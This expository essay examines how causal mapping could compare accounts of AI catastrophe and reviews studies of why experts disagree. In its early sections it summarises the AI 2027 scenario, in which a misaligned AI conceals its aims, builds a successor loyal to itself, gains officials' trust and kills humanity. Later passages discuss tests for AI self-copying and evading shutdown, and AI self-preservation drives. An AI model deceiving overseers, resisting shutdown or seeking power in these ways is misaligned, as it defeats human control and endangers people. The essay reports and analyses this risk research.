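# Using group causal mapping to compare competing accounts of AI catastrophe

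## Threat models and cause maps

Group causal mapping is a family of methods for drawing several people's beliefs about cause and effect as diagrams, then comparing or combining the diagrams. Political scientists, operational researchers (who build models to help organisations make decisions) and system modellers developed these methods, mostly from the 1970s onwards, for problems on which people held different and complicated views. The methods seem well suited to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, because its main positions are causal arguments, mostly set out in long essays that are hard to compare.

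A threat model is an account of the steps by which AI could cause a catastrophe, or of why those steps would fail. The term comes from computer security, where it describes who might attack a system and how. Including sceptics' accounts stretches the term a little, but a sceptic who explains which step would fail, and why, makes the same kind of causal claims as someone who expects a catastrophe, and one diagram can show both.

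### Three accounts of where AI leads

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI systems to speed up AI research. By September 2027 its model Agent-4 outdoes any human researcher but is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the ones its developers wrote down. It is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and could not separate honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of the misalignment, but a committee of company and government representatives, worried about a Chinese rival two months behind, votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's ends. Superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. Agent-5 becomes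 the trusted adviser of officials and strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 the system that replaces them both kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which humans keep control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that does not require a scheming AI. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without human work and thought. In the United States, labour has long received about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI becomes better than people at working and advising, firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that do not, wages and the purchasing power they provide dwindle, and a state that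 lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to heed its citizens. Meanwhile, companies spend their growing wealth on shaping law and opinion, which brings them more wealth. Eventually, humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not be able to feed themselves. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that such steps would fail. It compares AI with electricity. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric motors had barely shown up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories before they gained much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, over decades, since new methods have to be turned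 into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on rising, but deny that AI must gain power as a result, because organisations hand consequential decisions to a system only after it has proved reliable in lesser ones, and can audit it, monitor it and limit its access. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. They worry more about inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

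### Why the essays are hard to compare

The differences matter for policy. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few actors and want societies to become more resilient, in part by making AI widely available for defence. An official choosing between these positions would want to know exactly where the accounts disagree, which is hard to find in the texts.

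The first obstacle to comparing these accounts is that they define key terms differently. *AI 2027* calls a model aligned when it has taken on the written principles its developer trained it to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor call a system misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user. Kulveit and colleagues also apply "alignment" to economies and states, and mean the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. An economy full of obedient AI systems could be aligned in the first two senses but not the third. "Strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) is also disputed. Before authors from both camps could agree on anything in their joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they had to define the term as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans. Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor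 held that strong AGI is a property of a system together with its environment, so no laboratory could build it in isolation.

The accounts also cover different time spans. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues proceed almost month by month through 2027 and then year by year to 2030. The six core claims of Kulveit and colleagues carry no dates. Narayanan and Kapoor think in decades and decline to look beyond the world they describe. They present that world as the median outcome, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Comparing the two forecasts directly therefore means comparing a median with a mode.

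How detailed a scenario is depends on what its author thinks a forecast is for. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working a story out in detail yields specific hypotheses, even if any particular one is unlikely. A reader can therefore reject half the events in *AI 2027* and still accept its threat model. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), decline to write a rival scenario because they think the exercise is meaningful only within the other side's worldview. Scenarios also leave some premises unstated. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, some of them only implicitly.

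Two accounts can also reach the same outcome by different routes. *AI 2027* and *Gradual Disempowerment* both end with humanity unable to steer its own future, but only *AI 2027* depends on an AI deliberately seeking power. Calling one "sudden" and the other "gradual" obscures how much they overlap. In *AI 2027*, about two and a half years pass between the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control and the month in which the AI kills them. For most of that time the economy booms while people matter less and less to it, so a reader who started at 2029 could mistake the story for the gradual scenario.

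The camps also disagree about which claims are cruxes, meaning claims that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about them. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, treats recursive self-improvement as the central disagreement. This is a loop in which AI builds better AI, and the project expects it to begin within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss the loop because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. Comparing near-term forecasts does not help much either. According to the joint statement, participants from both sides spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none, although their long-run views remained wildly different. Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of their thesis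 is its "underlying causal framework" rather than any particular impact it predicts, and a causal framework can be drawn as a map.

### The parts of a cause map

A cause map is a diagram of concepts with arrows between them. A concept is usually something that can be higher or lower, such as "effective human oversight". An arrow, or link, means that an increase in one concept raises another, marked with a plus sign, or lowers it, marked with a minus sign. Many mappers record only the sign, but others give each link a weight from -1 to 1 to show how strong they think the influence is.

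Narayanan and Kapoor reduce the dispute to a chain from AI capability, to the power that AI systems hold, to loss of control. They say that people who fear superintelligence have given up on breaking the link between capability and power, and try to make powerful AI safe through alignment. They would instead keep capable systems from gaining power. The map below rewords the last concept as "human control". Its weights are illustrative and do not come from the essays.

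| Link | Sign | Takeover view | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability → power held by AI systems | plus | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Power held by AI systems → human control | minus | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| Human control → power held by AI systems | minus | -0.5 | -0.5 |

The path effect, which is the product of the weights along a chain, roughly measures how one concept affects another. From capability to human control, it is 0.9 × -0.8 = -0.72 on the takeover view and 0.2 × -0.8 = -0.16 on the other. The second link has the same weight on both views, so the whole difference comes from the first.

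People can also have the same path effect but different beliefs about the links. Suppose one person gives the first two links weights of 0.9 and -0.4, and another gives them 0.4 and -0.9. Both path effects are -0.36, so the two people would appear to agree in a survey that asked only how far capability threatens control. But a policy that cut the first weight by 0.1 would improve the path effect by 0.04 in the first person's map and by 0.09 in the second's.

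The third link in the table closes a loop. It represents Kulveit and colleagues' argument that people who have lost influence are less able to resist losing more. A loop with an even number of minus signs reinforces any change that enters it, and a loop with an odd number counteracts the change. This loop has two, so it is reinforcing. People can easily leave out loops when they turn an essay into a diagram. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of gradual disempowerment in which AI capability leads to widespread use, use pushes people out of paid work, and people can no longer afford to live. That chain follows the economic part of the argument. A map also needs arrows from economic power to politics and culture, and from there back to the economy, to show why nobody stops the process.

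### Four traditions of mapping

The political scientist Robert Axelrod edited *Structure of Decision* (1976), whose contributors went through records of what political leaders had said and coded each causal assertion as a signed link. Axelrod's own study mapped the deliberations of a British government committee that debated policy towards Persia in 1918. The purpose was to explain decisions by the beliefs the decision makers had voiced. The maps were large and contained almost no loops. This may be because politicians seldom think in terms of feedback or because they seldom talk that way in committee, and it is impossible to tell which from coded text.

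Management scientists Colin Eden and Fran Ackermann developed Strategic Options Development and Analysis (SODA) for groups that have to negotiate a decision. In *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, Pyrko and Dörfler trace its roots to psychologist George Kelly's theory of personal constructs (1955), in which people make sense of events through contrasts and similarities. A concept in a SODA map therefore often names its opposite. In Pyrko and Dörfler's small example map of one author's plans, the central concept is writing a conference paper rather than missing the deadline, and a holiday in Portugal has a minus link to it. Such contrasts would matter in the AI debate, where "human control rather than AI control" and "human control rather than control by one company" are different concepts. The mapper usually works from interviews or a live meeting and can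 merge individual maps into one for the group. Members can then argue about an item on the map without considering whose idea it was.

System dynamics began with Jay Forrester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1950s. Its practitioners also draw loops, but they usually go on from the map to model how a problem behaves over time. To do this, they write equations for quantities that build up and drain away, such as stocks of goods or numbers of trained staff, and simulate them. From the 1980s onwards, some practitioners ran workshops where the people who own the problem build the model together with a facilitator, a practice known as group model building. Pyrko and Dörfler note that modellers have used Eden and Ackermann's maps as the first stage of system dynamics studies.

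In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko introduced fuzzy cognitive maps, which add weights to the links in Axelrod's diagrams and are run step by step until the concepts settle. In the simplest version, each concept is either on or off. At each step, one adds up the weights of the links to a concept from all the concepts that are on. A total above zero switches the concept on, a total below zero switches it off, and a total of zero leaves it unchanged. In the example, capability and human control start on and AI power starts off. With the takeover weights, AI power receives 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4 and switches on. One step later, human control receives -0.8, switches off and stays off. With the normal-technology weights, AI power receives 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3 and stays off, and nothing changes. Running a map this way works out what a set of beliefs implies when it contains loops, which few people can do in their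 heads. One can also run the map on the average of several people's weights.

A Bayesian network also has concepts and arrows, but it uses probabilities instead of signs and weights. For every concept, the modeller must state how likely it is under each combination of its causes. Suppose that capability is high, that AI systems then gain great power with probability 0.9, and that humans lose control with probability 0.8 if this happens and 0.02 if it does not. The probability of losing control is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.722. The resemblance to the path effect of -0.72 is superficial, because the probability is a forecast, and a forecaster who makes many of them can be scored, whereas a path effect has no unit and no event could contradict it. A Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so to include the third link a modeller would have to split the concepts by date, so that human control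 in one year affects AI power in the next.

### Recording beliefs and estimating what is true

A causal map can record what people believe or estimate how the world works. A record is good if the person recognises it as their own view, even if that view is mistaken, whereas an estimate has to match events. Axelrod's coded transcripts are records, while system dynamics simulations and Bayesian networks usually serve as estimates. Fuzzy cognitive maps are harder to classify, because running one produces what looks like a prediction from inputs that are opinions.

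Pyrko and Dörfler stress that a map records only those of a person's thoughts that bear on one problem at the time of mapping. They add that once a group has reworked a shared map, it no longer represents any particular person's thoughts and has become a device for negotiating consensus. Such a map may be just what a management team needs, but citing it as evidence of what the members believed when they came in would be a mistake, and citing their agreement as evidence that the causal links are real would be a worse one.

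This distinction matters especially for AI risk because some participants doubt that the risk can be estimated. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation because there is no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The figures are therefore personal judgments, they argue, and often vary by orders of magnitude. If they are right, a Bayesian network of AI takeover only records its maker's beliefs, and readers should treat it as such a record. Their objection does not apply to maps that are openly presented as records of belief. For example, the joint statement of November 2025 gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030 for Daniel Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Thomas Larsen. A careful map of the reasoning behind those dates could be accurate even if all three dates are wrong.

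## What experts on AI risk disagree about

A cause map can show where people disagree only if they disagree about causes. Two people may draw the same causal links and still reach opposite conclusions because they use a word differently, want different things or trust different kinds of evidence. How much mapping can contribute to the AI debate therefore depends on how much of that debate is about causes.

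### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a journal version followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

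Eleven participants were sceptics who, in an earlier tournament, had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, generalists with outstanding forecasting records, and two were experts in the field. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the concerned group's members. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

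The groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, mostly ones that events would settle by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

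Views hardly moved. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, a reason that had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Small changes are not unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of 29 scholars who had completed one, found that such projects more often led to deeper understanding than to a clear winner. About 34% of respondents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

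Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate, since each group could summarise most of the other's arguments. Sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the concerned group listed this among the sceptics' best arguments. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out when they summarised the concerned group's case. This is a disagreement about causal structure, but a map with only signs and weights would miss it, because it does not record whether several causes must act together or whether any one of them is enough.

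### How little the best crux would settle

The most promising crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of the pair at the median on their measure. The sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found these abilities, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.22% and the concerned participant's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they did not, the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Both people thought the second outcome more likely. On a logarithmic measure that weights the outcomes by their probability,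 the question would be expected to close 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points.

That number is small, but some of the other 95% of the disagreement may still be about causes. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, so the sceptics' expected changes had to be small. Nobody estimated the combined effect of several cruxes. Most of the causal chain that the two groups were arguing about lies after 2030, too late for near-term questions to cover.

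The concerned group and the sceptics both gave a median probability of close to 90% that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would be developed by 2100. But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be capable of, but disagreed about how quickly that capability would lead to power. Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with those who fear a takeover about this link between capability and power.

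Participants disagreed about how their estimate of the risk would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said their estimate would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. Both camps were divided. Most participants seem to have treated growth as a clue to what kind of world they were in, rather than as a cause. One concerned participant reasoned that if humanity had survived a year of such growth, it had probably survived the arrival of superintelligence too. A mapper who turned these answers directly into plus and minus links would be recording inferences as causes.

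All of these forecasts date from the spring of 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. The participants were also chosen for their disagreement, and most of the sceptics were not AI specialists. The study is better evidence about why two opposed groups still disagree than about how expert opinion is distributed.

### What podcast guests' arguments consist of

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the disagreement more directly, without using participants. The study used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, between April 2018 and March 2026. It was first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026.

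The models summarised each guest's statements about the risks and effects of AI and then extracted reasoning chains, each consisting of a conclusion and the premises that support it. Two models did each task independently and a third compared their work and made the final decision. They sorted the premises into five types:

- Factual premises concern what is or was the case, for example that a perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
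- Forecasts concern what will happen, for example that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- Causal premises concern what produces or prevents something else, for example that a personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages before they reach its user.
- Definitional premises concern what a term covers, for example that an argument nobody can test is not science.
- Evaluative premises concern what is good or desirable, for example that contact with real people is preferable to contact with AI.

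For each pair of chains with opposing conclusions, the models then looked for divergences, meaning incompatible claims about the same proposition. A divergence is derivative if settling another one would resolve it; otherwise it is a root. One example compares the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers catastrophic risks overstated, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers superintelligence impossible to control permanently. The models found seven divergences between them, of which three were roots: whether AI capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up (a forecast), whether good AI systems could contain rogue ones (a causal claim), and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following each new technology applies to risks that allow no second chance (a factual claim). The other four, including a dispute over whether developers can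 reliably build obedience into AI systems, depended on the first root.

The corpus contained 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs, of which the models classified 7,526 as contradictory. The table compares the types of premise the speakers used with the types on which they diverged. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the other four types.

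| Type | Share of all premises | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5% | about 4% |

Facts were the most common kind of premise but a much less common source of disagreement. Causal claims and forecasts together made up two-thirds of the roots of disagreement, which is encouraging for causal mapping. Causal claims can be drawn as links. Forecasts are harder to map because they are usually about a concept's level at some date, which a map of signs and weights leaves out but a Bayesian network with dated concepts could include. A plain cause map would therefore capture about 40% of the roots, and it would need probabilities and dates to approach two-thirds.

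The proportions differ by topic. In the debate about jobs, forecasts alone accounted for 47.8% of roots. In the debate about AI companions, differences in value judgments made up about a third of roots, but the sample was small and this share was not statistically significantly higher than the share of premises that were value judgments.

### How far to trust the percentages

All 7,526 pairs come from the same 193 conclusions, so the number of pairs overstates the size of the study. Koçak and colleagues therefore resampled the conclusions instead of the pairs. Causal roots exceed causal premises by 11.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 16.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to which conclusions happened to be in the corpus.

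Errors by the models are a more serious worry. Two doctoral students extracted chains by hand from 30 of the summaries, then reviewed the models' chains for the same summaries. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains. In June 2026, after the authors improved the procedure, both students accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But the models had written the summaries, and the students checked only the extraction. The percentages in the table also depend on the later steps, in which the models find divergences, assign them types and decide which are roots. For those steps, the study reports how often the models agreed with each other.

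The published example gives some reason for caution about these steps. The first root sets LeCun's premise that superintelligence will emerge gradually against Yampolskiy's premise that AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Both could be true. LeCun and Yampolskiy actually disagree about whether control can keep pace, which sounds more causal than predictive. Four other divergences supposedly depend on this root. The other two roots both rest on Yampolskiy's premise that an existential failure allows no second chance, yet one is labelled "causal" and the other "factual". If such cases are common, the boundaries between causal, factual and forecast divergences are unclear. This confusion is less likely to affect the low share of evaluative divergences.

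Another objection to it is that people often leave their values unstated, so a transcript may contain little trace of a moral disagreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models also infer premises a speaker needs but never states, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the corpus were inferred this way. This only partly answers the objection, because the models add what an argument needs to be coherent, and an argument can be coherent without including the value that motivates the speaker. For example, someone who cares little about people born after 2100 can give a complete technical case for not worrying without mentioning that view.

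Their second reply is that participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had months for unstated values to surface, and the disagreements found were still about causes and forecasts. This is weaker support than it seems, because the participants were estimating the probability of a defined event, and two people with the same beliefs should give the same estimate even if their values are opposite. Values matter more when the question is what to do, as Koçak and colleagues' own comparison of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with the investor Ray Dalio shows. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their root divergences are causal, and two are evaluative, including whether a transition that benefits people on average still calls for urgent policy. The finding that values play a minor part may therefore apply to disagreements about how dangerous AI is but not to disagreements about how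 much danger to accept.

One host chose the podcast guests, who include investors and entrepreneurs as well as researchers, so they are not a representative sample of experts. The paper calls them "expert and expert-adjacent". The conversations also lean towards science and technology. Comparing divergences with the premises that speakers used partly corrects for that leaning, but not for the absence of people who were never invited. The results describe an influential public debate, and generalising them to AI researchers would require other evidence.

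### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Field (2025) surveyed researchers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

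Many respondents barely knew the terms usually used to argue for concern about AI. Some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check, and even for the alignment problem it was 33%. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas, and Field concludes that better communication should start with the basic concepts.

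The correlation does not show that ignorance causes scepticism. People who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and safety researchers know its terms because they work with them. The adversarial collaboration is also evidence against explaining scepticism by ignorance alone, since its sceptics read the main arguments, questioned experts, spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still ended near 0.1%. But that group was small and unusual, and unfamiliarity could matter more among researchers who have never looked into the question. Field's survey had a 10% response rate, so it is unclear how many such researchers there are.

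The survey also found that respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who thought advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" perspectives. They resemble the main division that Koçak and colleagues found on existential risk, between people who see AI as something its makers design and people who see its behaviour as emerging in ways the makers cannot foresee.

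Field draws the correlations as a network of beliefs, in which a line means only that people who hold one belief tend to hold the other. The lines don't represent causes in the world or steps in anyone's reasoning, so the network is not a cause map, though it could easily be mistaken for one. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. There are sensible ways to hold both views, but knowing which one a respondent had in mind requires their reasoning as well as their agreement scores.

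### Ranking risks without their causes

The largest recent exercise has the same limitation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions, which is a far lower threshold than human extinction.

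The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as before. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The top five risks were almost tied in average severity, scoring between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5.

These figures give policymakers an idea of how worried the panel was, but they do not show how the experts thought the harm would come about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that two experts rating the same risk may have pictured different causal pathways. The ranking also lists causes alongside their effects. "Competitive dynamics", one of the top five, refers to races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe systems more likely. On a cause map, it would have arrows leading to several other risks on the list. A policy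 that slowed these races might reduce all of those risks, but the ranking does not reflect that wider benefit.

The experts could explain their ratings, and the organisers shared these comments, with summaries, in the next round. Some comments contained causal claims. One expert argued that power centralisation is persistent because the organisations that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits, in a self-reinforcing process. The Delphi study left this claim as a comment attached to a score, whereas a mapper would draw it as a loop and could then find out who else believed it.

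### Definitions, values and general outlooks

Definitions were the smallest source of root divergences in the podcast debate on existential risk, but the method may undercount them. It looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition, so if two speakers use "control" or "alignment" in different senses, a model may record a causal dispute when they differ only in wording. Speakers also left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated. Cause maps can hide the same problem, because people may use the same label for different concepts. Sometimes people disagree about the definition itself. Eugenia Kuyda, who argues that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman disagree about whether relief from an artificial companion counts as the good in question, not about measured loneliness. No link in a map could settle that disagreement.

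Disagreements about values raise a similar difficulty. A map can show that a policy would reduce one harm and increase another, but choosing between the harms depends on values. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely empirical, and disagreement about who is responsible for them as largely normative. People's views on whether companies that supply computing power should be responsible for harm done with it depend partly on who they think ought to be liable, so more data would not settle the question.

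General outlooks are harder still to represent, because they affect how a person reads the whole map. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the precedent that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Two people with identical maps could therefore give very different forecasts. Suppose they agree that a catastrophe would require five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Multiplying gives about 33%. One of them may accept that figure, while the other forecasts 1% because they think long arguments about unprecedented events are usually wrong somewhere.

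The two groups also differed over whose judgment counted as evidence. The median concerned participant would have lowered their estimate of the risk from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates by 2030, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs.

These may not be differences of outlook. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, one reader objected that trust in long arguments is a worldview only if the concerned group shows it on other subjects too, and might otherwise be special pleading about AI. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions the two sides are defending, since someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can point to the record. The institute lists as an open question whether the two groups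 would differ in the same way when debating other subjects.

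## Drawing out one person's map

A mapper can get the reasoning that surveys and rankings leave out by interviewing the person, or reconstruct it from something they have written. Interviews are better when possible, because the person can correct the map.

### Mapping an interview

An interview usually starts with a broad question. *Aggregated Causal Maps* (Nadkarni and Nah, 2003) gives an example in which the interviewer asks a house buyer what factors would matter in deciding on a particular house. The buyer mentions its features, the financing and the price. The interviewer then follows up on each of these phrases until the buyer has nothing to add, using yes-or-no questions only to clear up ambiguities. For AI risk, the opening question might be "What could lead to people permanently losing control of advanced AI, or prevent it?" The words "or prevent it" let a sceptic answer without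 first accepting that loss of control is likely.

Suppose an interviewee replies that AI companies need to oversee their systems properly. The mapper writes down "close oversight". To find consequences, the mapper asks, "Why does that matter?" If the answer is that misaligned systems would otherwise go unnoticed, the mapper draws an arrow from oversight to undetected misalignment. To find causes, the mapper asks, "What leads to that?" and draws an arrow to oversight from each cause the interviewee names, such as the pace of new releases. Causal Map, a company that makes mapping software, describes a version in which the interviewer picks the starting topics and asks for causes, effects, causes of the causes and effects of the effects. If the mapper asks only "why?", the interviewee may explain why oversight is poor rather than why it matters, and the arrow would then point the wrong way.

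The mapper also asks what each concept contrasts with. Two people who both call for more oversight could mean different things, such as close rather than nominal examination of what a system does, or oversight by regulators rather than by developers. The contrast also determines which end of the scale counts as high, and so the sign of each link to the concept. If the mapper renames "close oversight" as "nominal oversight", every link between it and another concept changes sign.

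The direction of an arrow doesn't always follow word order. Nadkarni and Nah point out that the cause comes before "leads to" but after "because". To find the arrow's sign, the mapper can ask what would happen to the second concept if the first rose and nothing else changed. Pyrko and Dörfler delete arrows that merely summarise a chain. If fast releases weaken oversight and weak oversight hides misalignment, an extra arrow from releases to misalignment usually repeats the same claim, and in a weighted map it would count the influence twice. The arrow should stay if the person has a separate route in mind, for example that hurried training makes systems more likely to be misaligned.

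Weights are the least reliable part of the map. Nadkarni and Nah prefer to ask people directly how strong a link is rather than count how often they mention it, because the count depends on the length of the interview and on what the interviewer chose to ask. But direct answers also depend on the question. Shou and Smithson, in *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, found that both the average answer and the agreement between people could change substantially depending on whether the question was about the existence of a link, its strength or a prediction. A mapper should therefore ask everyone the question in the same words. Many people find it easier to choose between "slightly", "moderately" and "strongly" than to give a number. The mapper can turn these words into, say, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, but is then adding precision that the answers didn't have.

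Finally, the mapper reads the map back in plain sentences, such as "You think faster releases weaken oversight", and the person corrects it. Pyrko and Dörfler note that a mapper who draws during the interview can do this immediately, and can ask about gaps and inconsistencies before the interview ends. In their study of healthcare staff in Scotland, the mapper was a beginner and worked from recordings. At first he mapped about 35 statements per hour of interview. After redoing the maps from scratch twice and rereading the literature on the method, he mapped 70 to 100. They explain that beginners tend to lump statements together and leave out whatever seems irrelevant. The number of concepts in a map is therefore weak evidence of how complex a person's thinking is, especially when comparing maps drawn by different people.

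### Free concepts or a fixed list

In the interview described above, the interviewee chose the concepts, which is called free elicitation. A researcher can also give everyone the same list of concepts and ask, for each pair, whether the first raises the second, lowers it or does neither. According to Nadkarni and Nah, free elicitation shows the researcher what an expert's knowledge contains, while a fixed list shows whether it contains what the researcher expected. They recommend free elicitation for unfamiliar and ill-defined subjects, which surely include AI catastrophe.

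A fixed list of concepts makes maps much easier to compare, because everyone answers questions about the same links. It also separates links a person rejects from links they never thought to mention. But the list reflects its maker's view of the subject. Someone who had mainly read *AI 2027* would probably list hidden misalignment but might not think of institutions' dependence on AI. A person who fears gradual disempowerment could not then express their argument. The number of questions also grows quickly. A list of n concepts has n(n - 1) ordered pairs, so six concepts require 30 questions and twenty require 380.

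Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown (2004), in *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, compared pairwise questions with freehand drawing. The pairwise questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found the task harder, less engaging and less representative, which suggests that not all the extra detail was an improvement. Some of the extra links may have been beliefs people held but would not have thought to draw. Others were probably products of the questions, since people easily say yes when asked whether one plausible thing affects another.

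Hodgkinson argued that researchers should replace purely free maps with methods that include at least some common concepts. *On trees and triviality traps* replies that this would not have suited the research questions under discussion and would not solve every problem. The choice seems to depend on the purpose. Supplying a list of concepts would spoil a study of which considerations occur to people at all, but a researcher who wants to know whether two people disagree about a particular link has to ask them both about it.

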